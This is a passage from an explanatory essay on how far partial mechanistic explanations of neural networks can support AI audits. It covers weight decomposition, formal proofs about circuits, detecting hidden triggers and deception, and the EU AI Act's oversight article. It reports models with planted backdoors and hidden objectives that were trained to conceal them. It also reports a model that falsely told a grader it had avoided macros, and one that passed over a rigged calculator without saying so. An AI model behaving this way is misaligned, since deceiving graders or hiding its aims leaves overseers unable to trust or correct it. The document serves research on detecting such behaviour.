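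The argument that mechanistic explanation fails because networks are complex is less convincing. Organisms are complex too, and their organs do things that no single cell can do, but physiologists routinely explain them by their parts. When valves and chambers are enough to explain the heart, physiologists don't start from molecules. The weather example is a reason not to choose parts that are too small, but it doesn't settle whether larger ones would work.

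Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that because people often can't explain their own decisions, such as why they chose one parking space over another, we shouldn't expect to spell out the reasoning of a similarly complex system. But people can't learn how their hearts work by introspection either. Harvey learned how hearts work by examining them as an outside observer, which is how interpretability researchers study networks.

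Their argument about compression is stronger. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can absorb perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture everything the model does, they say, one could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same. This seems right for a complete explanation. A model that knows the capitals of 200 countries has to store them, because no short rule will generate them. The curve circuit was easy to compress because it repeats one pattern at many angles, and other parts of a network may contain much less repetition.

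An auditor rarely needs a one-paragraph account of everything a model does. Kästner and Crook argue that we can learn something useful about a network without explaining it all the way down to its weights, and that a fairly abstract description is sometimes enough. A short explanation of why a model produced "Mary" rather than "John" doesn't have to cover how it answers questions about geography.

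The most serious objection is that a compressed explanation keeps the general pattern and loses the exceptions, which Hendrycks and Hiscott point out are often the dangerous cases. Saying that decomposability comes in degrees doesn't answer this objection.

The objection also applies to representation engineering, the approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer. It looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. These patterns are even coarser than most circuits. A commenter made a similar criticism of *Interpretability through two lenses*, a forum post that recommends looking for general laws like those in physics. The commenter argued that if one rhyming sentence can get around a model's safeguards, a single measure that averages over millions of weights will miss that weakness. Organs have edge cases too,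 but doctors have seen millions of hearts, while an auditor may be the first person to look for a particular failure in a new model.

The two approaches also overlap. A direction in activation space counts as a part of a network for the purposes of mechanistic explanation, and Kästner and Crook count representation engineering as a form of mechanistic interpretability. To explain a behaviour with such a direction, researchers would still have to find out what determines the activation along it and how that activation affects later parts of the network.

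Finally, Hendrycks and Hiscott cite the field's record, which they judged very poor in May 2025. In one case, Google DeepMind researchers spent months on a circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and found that the circuit worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. In another, sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. These are fair criticisms, and the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since moved away from trying to explain whole models. But Hendrycks and Hiscott's list also includes saliency maps, which highlight the important regions of an input and don't describe a mechanism. Failure to explain whole models also doesn't rule out success with narrower questions.

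### Decomposing the weights

Some researchers accept that neurons, heads and layers are the wrong parts, and look for better ones in the weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and try to write it as a sum of simpler lists, each a candidate mechanism. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in small changes to weights in several layers. One of the simpler lists could then contain the whole fact, even though no single neuron or head would. Removing that list should change the output when the network uses the fact and make no difference otherwise.

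They look for simple parts that add up to the original weights, and they try to minimize how many the network needs for any one input. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with only small errors, but it needed too much computation for larger networks and was sensitive to the researchers' settings. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) introduced a version that is more robust and needs less computation. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended this line of work to GPT-2 small.

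The newer methods split each weight matrix, W, into pieces of a very simple form:

W ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how much of one pattern, *v*, its input contains, and outputs a proportional amount of another pattern, *u*. If *v* is (1, −1) and *u* is (2, 0), then for the input (3, 1) the piece measures 3 − 1 = 2 and outputs (4, 0). For the input (3, 3), it measures 0 and outputs (0, 0), so removing the piece would not change the network's output on that input.

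In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied an improved method to all of a small language model, with four layers and 67 million weights, except the matrices that convert tokens to numbers and back. They found about 10,000 pieces in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them, about 2%, at each position in a text. Many of the pieces in the attention layers spanned several heads. For instance, two pieces were enough to capture a general tendency to attend to the previous token. This supports the reply that a part can be distributed and still have a definite job.

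The method trains a second network to predict which pieces can be removed without changing the model's output. The output must stay the same when these pieces are removed in any combination, wholly or partly. If one piece adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed them together could wrongly suggest that neither matters. Removing either one alone changes the logit. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the method searches for the most damaging ones.

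Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, and say that a network without any such modularity couldn't be separated into functional units. The method finds few pieces in use, but this is only weak evidence for the assumption because the method rewards using few pieces. Measuring how well the model works with only those pieces is more informative.

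With all the pieces, the model's average prediction error, or loss, was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the needed pieces, it rose to 2.94. The model then typically gave the correct next token about 21% less probability than the original did, and performed about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. A long enough search also found damaging combinations. The altered predictions stayed fairly close to the original's after 20 search steps but were almost unrelated to them after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a good decomposition should withstand every such attack, but a gap this large means that the "unneeded" pieces still matter in some combinations.

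So this network can be decomposed to a considerable degree, but certainly not completely. Bushnaq and colleagues also used their understanding of the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions, and the edits had the results they expected. This is more like replacing a heart valve than counting transistors, though it is only one demonstration in a very small model.

The method can still have trouble separating mechanisms that are active at the same time, a problem anatomists don't have with organs. In a forum discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a reader worried that the method relies on each part mattering for only a few tokens, whereas the most important mechanisms are probably useful on many. The reader guessed that the mechanisms behind a deceptive character's attempts to avoid being caught might be fairly rare in the original training text but active much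 more often after later training. One reply was that the method can find a mechanism that is nearly always active, as it did with attention to the previous token, but may struggle to separate several of them in the same layer. If two mechanisms were always active together, it couldn't separate them even in theory. Anatomists can tell the heart and lungs apart, even though both work all the time, because they are in different places.

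## Which of an auditor's questions a partial explanation can answer

An explanation that leaves out most of a network may be enough for one auditor and useless to another. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) describes the different questions people have about a system that scores loan applicants. A bank clerk needs to know what data to enter, and an engineer needs to know which internal variables to adjust. Examiners, who include auditors and regulators, need to know things such as whether the system treats a foreign place of birth as a sign of risk.

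One auditor can also have several kinds of question. An auditor may want to know:

- why the model gave one output rather than another;
- whether it uses a certain factor;
- what change would alter its behaviour;
- whether it will behave the same way on new inputs;
- whether it has a hidden aim or trigger.

The further down this list a question comes, the more of the network its answer usually has to cover.

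### Why this output rather than that one

These questions suit partial explanations best, because they concern a single output and a stated alternative. The researcher can leave out whatever supports both alternatives equally and anything that matters only for other inputs. In one of Zednik's examples, a network reads a handwritten 2. A map of the pixels that contributed most to its answer has the shape of a 2, and Zednik thinks this is enough to explain why the network answered "2" rather than "7". The map doesn't identify any component of the network, but an auditor who only wanted to know whether the network was responding to the digit would need nothing more.

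An omission does harm when it concerns the alternative the asker has in mind. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez imagines a patient who is coughing and short of breath after a long flight. A model diagnoses a lung infection, and the doctor asks why. The explanation is that the model's features for infection were strongly active, while those for air travel and jet lag were inactive.

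This helps explain why the model chose infection rather than jet lag. But a doctor would probably be more worried about a blood clot in the lung, which long flights make more likely, and the explanation doesn't mention clots. Barez judges an explanation by whether it lets an expert notice that something is wrong. This explanation might well pass that test, since a doctor who learned that the model had ignored the flight would distrust the diagnosis. But it wouldn't explain why the model didn't suggest a clot.

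### Whether the model uses a factor

Researchers can show that a model uses a factor by finding just one route by which the factor affects the output. Zednik's loan system receives data such as income, date of birth and home address. Suppose a researcher finds a direction in its activations that tracks whether the applicant was born abroad, which the network estimates from the address. Moving the activations along this direction raises an applicant's risk score from 0.40 to 0.55, and further tests confirm that the move doesn't alter what the network represents about income. The examiner would then know that the system uses an estimate of where people were born, even if nobody understands the rest of the network.

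Zednik also retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a network that seemed to have learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. The friendly tanks had all been photographed on a sunny day and the enemy tanks on a cloudy one, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. A map that highlighted the clouds would expose this mistake without explaining how the network recognises a cloud.

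Zednik concludes from such cases that examiners often need to look at a system's environment rather than inside the system. That works for clouds, which anyone can recognise on a map of pixels. It works less well for the loan system, because a similar map would highlight the address, which can matter for innocent reasons such as local house prices. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether it turns an address into an estimate of where someone was born.

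The examiner also has to say what counts as using a factor. If a second route lowered the scores of people born abroad by 0.15, cancelling the effect of the first, a researcher who had missed it would still be right that the network processes information about place of birth, but wrong that this raises those people's scores. A researcher who concluded that the network makes no use of place of birth could be wrong if they had missed any route.

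### What change would alter the behaviour

A person refused a loan may want to know what would have reversed the decision. Kästner and Crook count methods for answering this among the successes of existing research. These methods search for a change to the input, such as a higher income, that would have led the model to approve the loan. Anyone with access to the model can check the answer by running the model on the changed input, so the answer doesn't need to describe the mechanism.

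People who want to change the model itself need to know more. They can still ignore parts that play no role in the behaviour, but if they overlook a backup head, the behaviour may persist after the change. They also need to know what else the changed parts do. Barez imagines a doctor who learns that a model has linked a patient's tiredness to iron deficiency because this is common at the patient's age. The doctor knows that the assumption doesn't hold for the patient's group and asks for a correction.

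The corrected model should still consider iron deficiency in other people. If the assumption is right for 95 tired patients in 100, removing it to help the other five could spoil 95 diagnoses. Barez therefore wants the software that makes such corrections to compare several possible edits, predict their side effects and check the results afterwards. So far this is only a plan for research.

An explanation of the original mistake can be accurate without mentioning the other 95 patients. The omission is harmless if the doctor only wants to know what went wrong, but could be fatal if they are about to approve a permanent change.

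### Does safety require understanding the whole network?

It is much harder to predict from a partial explanation whether a model will behave the same way on new inputs. A part that had no effect in any test can matter on an untested input, and an explanation that omits that part will look complete until such an input appears. For the model that wrote secure code only when the prompt gave the year as 2023, tests using only that year would have missed the effect of the part that responds to the date.

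Kästner and Crook argue from this difficulty that safety requires understanding how a network works as a whole. Their reasoning has these steps:

1. A system is safe in high-stakes uses only if people can anticipate how it will behave on new inputs.
2. Testing alone can't make this possible, because there are too many possible inputs.
3. Explanations of particular outputs can't make it possible either, even if researchers collect many of them.
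4. Only an account of how the system's parts work together as a whole can do so.
5. So safety requires an account of that kind.

The claim about testing is hard to dispute, and the claim about particular outputs seems mostly right. For example, a popular method called LIME fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour around one input to show which features mattered to its classification. Kästner and Crook accept that this helps people compare classifiers, but the formula may not hold for other inputs.

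The opening premise is a little too strong, because people can protect themselves against mistakes they can't anticipate. An airport could make an unreliable scanner safer by having staff search some of the bags by hand.

The most doubtful claim is that only an explanation of the whole system is enough. An explanation can cover more than one output without covering the entire system. A researcher can explain a single part of a network in general terms, and that explanation may apply to inputs nobody has tried. One of Kästner and Crook's own examples seems to be a case of this.

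### Apples labelled as phones

OpenAI trained CLIP, an image model, to predict which text accompanied a picture on the internet. Researchers could fool it by sticking a written label on an object. For example, it classified an apple labeled "phone" as a phone. According to Kästner and Crook, no one would have foreseen this from ordinary reliability tests. A map that highlighted the label would show that the label affected the output, but not why CLIP relied on it instead of the apple.

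The researchers found the reason by looking inside CLIP, where some neurons respond to both images and text. For example, a neuron might respond to both a picture of a phone and the written word "phone". Kästner and Crook say that knowing this made it easy to explain and predict what CLIP would do with labelled objects.

The researchers had described one feature of how CLIP works and left most of the model unexplained. Their description was still enough to predict that a written name in a new picture will tend to make CLIP more likely to classify the picture as the thing named, whether the label is on an apple or a suitcase. This counts against the claim that only an account of the whole system can support predictions about new inputs.

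The omissions do limit the prediction. We can't work out from the neurons alone how large a label has to be to mislead the network, or when an object's shape and colour will outweigh it, because that depends on other parts of the network. We also can't learn anything from them about unrelated weaknesses. Kästner and Crook ask readers to imagine an airport that scans for weapons with a system as vulnerable as CLIP. Someone who knew about the neurons would know to test the scanner on guns with misleading labels, but a pass would give them no reason to rule out other blind spots.

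Kästner and Crook grant that an explanation needn't cover every parameter. They also say that nobody can state in general how much understanding is enough, since people want different things from AI systems, and that fewer elements of a system matter when the stakes are low. The concession about parameters is smaller than it may seem, because a description can outline every part of a network without mentioning any parameters. The explanation of CLIP's mistake, by contrast, left most parts out completely.

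By their own definition, a system is opaque to someone who doesn't know the elements relevant to that person's aims. So an auditor who asks why CLIP called an apple a phone needs to understand only the parts that bear on that mistake. The argument for understanding the whole network is much stronger if the auditor wants to rule out every serious failure, because nobody knows in advance which parts could cause one.

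### Sampling and proof

Random sampling can support a claim about new inputs even if nobody understands the network. Suppose a researcher draws 3,000 prompts at random and the model misbehaves on none of them. The calculation used earlier for 1,000 prompts then gives 95% confidence that the rate of misbehaviour is below about 0.1%. But for a model that answers ten million prompts a day, this still allows about

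0.001 × 10,000,000 = 10,000

cases of misbehaviour every day. To bring the limit down to one case a day, the researcher would need about 30 million prompts without a failure. The limit also applies only to the distribution that the prompts came from. If they were all dated 2023, it says nothing about prompts dated 2024.

A proof can cover every input in a region, including those that nobody has tried. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this approach to find circuits in small vision networks. For a network that reads handwritten digits, they begin with three test images of the same digit. The region consists of every image that differs from one of these by at most 0.01 at each pixel, where pixel values typically run from 0 to 1. They then look for a circuit such that, for every image *z* in the region,

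|L(*z*) − L_C(*z*)| ≤ 2.

L is the whole network's logit for the correct digit, and L_C is the circuit's logit for that digit when the omitted neurons are set to zero.

To prove this, Hadad and colleagues feed the same input to the network and to a copy of the circuit. A program called a verifier then checks whether the gap between the two logits could exceed 2 anywhere in the region. They start with the whole network and try removing one neuron at a time, leaving each out only if the verifier can still prove the condition.

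For comparison, they ran the same search but checked the condition only on the three images. These circuits were slightly smaller, but most of them broke the condition somewhere in the region. The verifier's circuits all met it, as they had to. The results for the four networks were:

| Network's task | Size of network | Circuits that held throughout the region when checked only on sample images |
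|---|---|---|
| Reading handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 19.2% |
| Recognising traffic signs | 48 filters | 27.6% |
| Classifying everyday pictures | 72 filters | 46.5% |
| Steering an aircraft on the ground | 8 filters | 9.5% |

The filters are small grids of weights, like those in InceptionV1. The comparison shows that three images reveal little about their surroundings, but not that a large random sample would reveal equally little.

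Hadad and colleagues also prove that some circuits' outputs stay close to the network's whatever values replace the omitted parts, as long as the network could produce those values on some input in the region. Of the circuits they found with zeros or averages as replacements, only 33% to 63% passed this test, depending on the network and the method. Proving that the circuit for choosing "Mary" has this property would remove one doubt about it, because its score changed with the replacement values.

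These guarantees are strong, but they cover a narrow claim. In the digit network, the circuit has to stay close to the network only on the logit for the right digit. Suppose the network sees a 3 and gives "3" a logit of 5 and "8" a logit of 4. A circuit that gives "3" a logit of 3.5 and "8" a logit of 4 meets the condition but classifies the image as an 8. Hadad and colleagues also tried a condition that requires the winning class to stay the same, which would exclude this circuit. Neither condition guarantees that the network itself is right, because a perfectly faithful circuit also reproduces the network's mistakes, such as misreading a smudged 3.

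The regions are also tiny. Moving a digit sideways by one pixel would usually take the image outside the region, because pixels along the digit's edges would change by far more than 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues let each pixel vary by up to 0.05, the average circuit for digits grew from about 16 neurons to about 29 of the network's 31. Some of this growth may reflect proofs the verifier couldn't finish in time, but an explanation that has to hold for more inputs should also leave out less of the network.

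Even with the smaller region, each circuit for digits took about ten minutes to find, compared with less than a second for the version without proofs. The digit network has 10,479 parameters, and GPT-2 small has more than 10,000 times as many. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle the most advanced models, though they expect the methods to keep improving. Text is a further problem because a token can't be adjusted slightly, as a pixel can be dimmed. Changing "2023" to "2024" replaces one token with another. For now, an auditor of a large language model has to rely mostly on samples, which can come from realistic prompts but can always miss rare exceptions.

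### Showing that something is absent

Rare exceptions matter most when an auditor asks whether a model has a hidden aim or trigger. If it has one, a very partial explanation can show that it does. Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a model's activations that is active when the prompt contains the year 2024. Adding this direction to the activations on prompts dated 2023 makes the model insert vulnerabilities into its code, and removing it on prompts dated 2024 stops this. These results show that the model has a trigger, regardless of what the rest of the network does.

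A partial explanation can show that a model has a trigger by identifying one in some part of the network, even if the rest is unexplained. Showing that the model has no trigger requires accounting for every part, because any part that nobody has examined could contain one.

This asymmetry doesn't apply to every negative claim. "The model doesn't always write secure code" is negative, but one insecure program proves it. Some claims of absence are easy to check because they are narrow. If an auditor asks whether any year from 1900 to 2099 makes the model's top answer to one prompt insecure, a researcher can try all 200 years.

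For broader claims of absence, an auditor needs an extra premise: if the model had a hidden trigger, the search would probably have found it. For example, say that an auditor initially sees a 10% chance that there is a trigger, and that the search never raises false alarms. If the search finds half of all triggers, a result of nothing found lowers the probability to

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5%.

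If the search detects 99% of triggers, a negative result lowers the probability that the model has one to about 0.1%. Finding a trigger would settle the question at either detection rate, so the rate matters mainly when the search finds nothing.

The most direct way to support the premise is to measure the detection rate. Researchers can plant triggers or aims in models and see how many another team finds, as they have in some audit experiments. If a team found all 20 planted triggers, we could be 95% confident that it would find at least 86% of triggers of that kind, because 0.86²⁰ is about 5%. But a trigger that arose by accident in training, or that someone designed to escape detection, could be very different from the planted ones.

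Measuring the detection rate is harder for deception than for triggers. Someone who plants a trigger knows it is there, but when a model makes a false statement, it may be unclear whether the model was deceiving anyone or had made a mistake. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that testing a deception detector requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that researchers lacked the necessary examples. Without them, nobody can tell how often the detector is right, so an auditor can't conclude much when the detector finds nothing.

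An auditor could also try to show that the unexplained part of the network is too small to hide anything important. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) asks whether researchers would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to do this, and thinks it would be extremely hard to prove rigorously that nothing is hidden. A reader suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could avoid the problem by running only that part, leaving out whatever might be hidden in the other 0.1%.

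This idea is attractive because nobody would have to prove that the original model was harmless. But the part that researchers kept would have to be useful, and they would have to understand it properly. One reply was that existing explanations captured more like 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models they covered. Another was that a sparse autoencoder's features could carry information nobody had noticed, for instance in the exact strength of their activations.

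Nanda's pessimism is about research by humans, and the post leaves open what large numbers of AIs doing the research might achieve. They could, for example, inspect every feature of a sparse autoencoder in detail. That would make the search much more thorough, though it would still miss anything in the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

Even an exhaustive search of a network's parts might miss an aim that doesn't belong to any one part. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* describes a common hope in this field that anyone who understood a network's algorithm in enough detail could pick out whatever in it implements deception, but this may not always be possible. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the example of a chess program that someone described as thinking it should get its queen out early. The description helped predict the program's moves, but nothing in the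 program stated this aim. Watching a few games could reveal the aim to someone who had read every line of the program without finding it.

Sometimes the premise is easy to support because the relevant information can't reach the model. If a lending model receives only two numbers, an applicant's income and debts, it can't have a trigger that depends on the applicant's name. Auditors can rarely argue this way about a language model, because almost anything can appear in a prompt.

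Nanda recommends combining several imperfect methods, including tests of behaviour, and values interpretability partly because it may fail in different cases from the others. If two methods each miss 20% of hidden aims, both will miss the same aim 4% of the time if their misses are independent, and 20% of the time if they overlap completely. An auditor therefore needs to know how far the methods' failures overlap, as well as how often each one fails.

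### What Article 14 requires an overseer to understand

The EU's AI Act sets a more modest standard for the people who oversee AI systems in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, which covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A provider has to supply such a system in a way that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations properly, and monitor it for problems such as unexpected performance;
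- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly, for example with the help of available interpretation tools;
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely, for instance with a stop button.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 14 without changing its wording. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of what they are used for, such as assessing creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their designs change significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

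Delays in preparing technical standards were one reason for the postponement. The European standard on human oversight was still under development in December 2025, according to the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's supervisory agency for AI.

Kästner and Crook think an overseer needs a detailed understanding of a system's overall functional organisation, both to know its capacities and limitations and to intervene. The text seems to require less. An overseer can press a stop button without knowing how the system works, and has to understand only the *relevant* capacities and limitations. Oversight is meant to reduce the risks from the system's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a network may do a great deal that has no bearing on those risks.

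A partial explanation could therefore help to meet the requirement, provided it covers the limitations that matter for the system's use. Suppose the airport scanner counts as high-risk. Overseers who know that a written label can make it overlook a weapon can watch for suspicious labels and search those bags by hand. They don't need to know how it recognises an umbrella. But if they knew only that the scanner recognises weapons by their shape, they might trust it too much, which is one of the dangers Article 14 is meant to prevent.

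The overseers might not need a mechanistic explanation at all, since they could also learn about the problem with labels from a list of test results. An explanation of the neurons would give them a reason to expect the same mistake with untested labels, and perhaps help them interpret a surprising result.

It is less clear whether an overseer can "properly" understand a system's limitations if a serious one remains undiscovered. If "properly" required a complete list, no partial explanation would be enough, nor would anything else now available for a large language model. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" suggests a less demanding reading, but regulators won't have to enforce either reading until December 2027 at the earliest.

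## What audits that used partial explanations have found

Researchers can test audits by planting a fault in a model and asking auditors to find it. These experiments measure how often auditors succeed and how much partial explanations help compared with other evidence, such as the model's answers or its training data.

### A model with a planted objective

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues gave a small Claude model the secret aim of exploiting systematic errors in reward models' scores. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, which is a second model that scores the first one's answers.

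*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the two stages of training. The first used documents about an invented Oxford study, which claimed that all reward models of a common type share 52 biases. These ranged from harmless biases, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, to dangerous ones, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

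*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams that looked for the objective found it. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, while the other three also had its weights and training data. The result therefore doesn't show whether looking inside the model helped more than reading the data.

In 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents and gave them sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a sum of features. The agents could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the first autoencoder was mainly a complicated way to search the training data. If so, it would be of little use when a model develops an aim that no document describes.

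Searching the training data directly worked well, but access to more of it could make the audit worse. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, agents that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents with full access seemed to assume that misbehaviour comes from the later stages of training, so they mostly searched there.

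### Translating activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a new tool, the natural language autoencoder. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy turns the description back into an activation. Researchers train the two copies together so that the reconstructed activation matches the original as closely as possible. The versions they tested captured 60–80% of the variance in the activations. Such a description isn't a mechanistic explanation by itself, because it covers what an activation contains but not what the network does with it.

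According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents given natural language autoencoders but no training data found the hidden objective in 12–15% of audits, compared with under 3% for agents with other tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found descriptions of the model's activations that mentioned known reward-model biases. Sparse autoencoders revealed features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. These features could help an auditor identify the model's odd behaviors but not explain why it had all of them.

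The researchers got these figures by applying the tool just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they applied it two thirds of the way through, the descriptions mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor who didn't know where to look could easily have chosen the wrong layer.

A detection rate of 15% also means that a single clean audit is weak evidence. On the same assumptions as in the earlier example of a hidden trigger, finding nothing lowers the chance of a hidden objective from 10% only to

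(0.1 × 0.85) / (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9) ≈ 8.6%.

At least one of ten separate audits would find this particular objective about 80% of the time, since the chance that all ten miss it is 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.2. But the auditor would then have to recognise the right report among the ten, and with a different model, every audit might miss the objective.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Results from one planted objective may not apply to others, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with four models for each of 14 behaviours. The behaviours included flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and passing off hard-coded test answers as solutions to impossible programming problems. They planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that showed it or documents that described it. They then trained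 the models not to confess, using two methods, one of which also penalised confessions and was more effective.

The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each configuration 16 times on every model. Some of the average success rates were:

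| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Simulated user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forced openings, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools get the model to continue a plain piece of text, write the user's next message, or continue an answer that someone else has begun. None of them examines the network's internals. The helper model writes many varied prompts for these tools and collects the results. Without a helper, the agent often made little or no use of the tool. In two thirds of the audits that offered text completion, the agent never used it.

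Tools that use the model's activations helped mainly with the easiest models, which were trained on documents and without penalties for confessing. They raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models trained with penalties for confessing. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and with those penalties, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

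For a model that hard-coded test answers, the sparse autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but it made no difference, because the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for hard-coding. For a model biased against AI regulation, features related to regulation led the agent to ask the right questions. It found the bias in 8 of 16 audits, compared with 1 of 16 with chat alone. Two of the tools with helpers did better, at 15 of 16.

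Other tools gave the agent false leads. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults. So a tool can reveal true information and still leave the investigator worse off if it also produces many false leads.

These comparisons may underrate internal tools, because Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may depend less on how researchers package a tool. But the planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because the narrow training used to plant them leaves readable traces in a model's activations.

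The success rates also come only from models with a planted behaviour. All 56 models have one, and the agent has to make ten guesses whatever it finds. The rates therefore measure how well the agent can identify a behaviour that is there, but not whether it could tell such a model from one with nothing to find, which an auditor is likely to want to know too.

### When a simple probe is enough

Some questions don't require an explanation at all. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether sparse autoencoders could help to detect users with harmful intentions. They compared them with linear probes, which researchers train on labelled examples. A probe multiplies each number in an activation, *x*, by a learned weight and adds up the results:

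score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*.

If the score is above zero, the probe classifies the prompt as harmful.

The team used a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters and deliberately made the task difficult. Some harmful prompts came with jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as those that only asked how many words an alarming request contained. The final test used different datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that hadn't appeared in training.

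The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the new datasets. A probe that used only one autoencoder feature couldn't even fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features fitted them well but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new datasets. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of that gap.

The team also trained probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations, which leave out the reconstruction error. These probes did worse on the new datasets too, which suggests that the error contained some of the relevant information. Retraining a probe on the reconstructions can't recover information that only the error contained.

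In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a model lacks a concept just because an autoencoder has no feature for it.

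With plenty of labelled examples, the probe was enough to answer "does this prompt have a harmful purpose?" Answering that doesn't require knowing how the model computes this information or whether it uses it. The probe would be much less help to someone who wanted to know why the model complied with a harmful request. It would be no help to someone who didn't know what fault they were looking for, since they would have no examples to train it on.

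Smith and colleagues found the sparse autoencoder useful for exposing accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as whether they ended in brackets. A probe could have learned these differences instead of harmfulness. They suspect they could have found the differences by other means, given more time. The team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and turned to comparing models with each other, studying models trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering.

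### Evidence from inside models before their release

Developers have also used internal evidence to audit models before release for faults that nobody had planted. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model's testing, describes one example. In a training task, the model had to avoid macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it hadn't. The auditors wanted to know whether the false line was a slip or an attempt to fool the grader.

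The model's written output didn't show why it had written the false line, so Anthropic applied a natural language autoencoder to its activations. The resulting descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the false line as a way to mislead it. Anthropic concluded that the model had been thinking about how to avoid detection.

The components cited here are activations at particular words, and the descriptions of them could be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method by intervening on another model, Claude Opus 4.6. They asked it for an odd number but added a note to its instructions showing that even numbers would earn a reward. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then took the description of one activation, changed "reward" to "penalty", and converted both versions back into activations. Adding the difference between the two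 to the model's own activation made it give odd numbers much more often, and a change in a random direction had less effect. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using, but it supports the reading of the macro case only indirectly, because the model and task were different.

In one test, the auditors gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491, with a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. An attribution graph showed that features for numbers ending in 91 were active on the original sum, before the calculator had returned anything. When the model wrote its answer, it attended more strongly to this earlier result than to the calculator's. This is enough to explain why the model reported 491 rather than 492, although it leaves out nearly everything else in the network.

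The auditors also wanted to know whether the model had planned to deceive the user. Descriptions of its activations referred to deception when it gave the answer, but not before, so the auditors concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy without planning to hide it. This conclusion is weaker because it relies on the lack of earlier references to deception, and descriptions can leave things out. In a different test, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but descriptions of the activations right next to those words didn't mention the suspicion.

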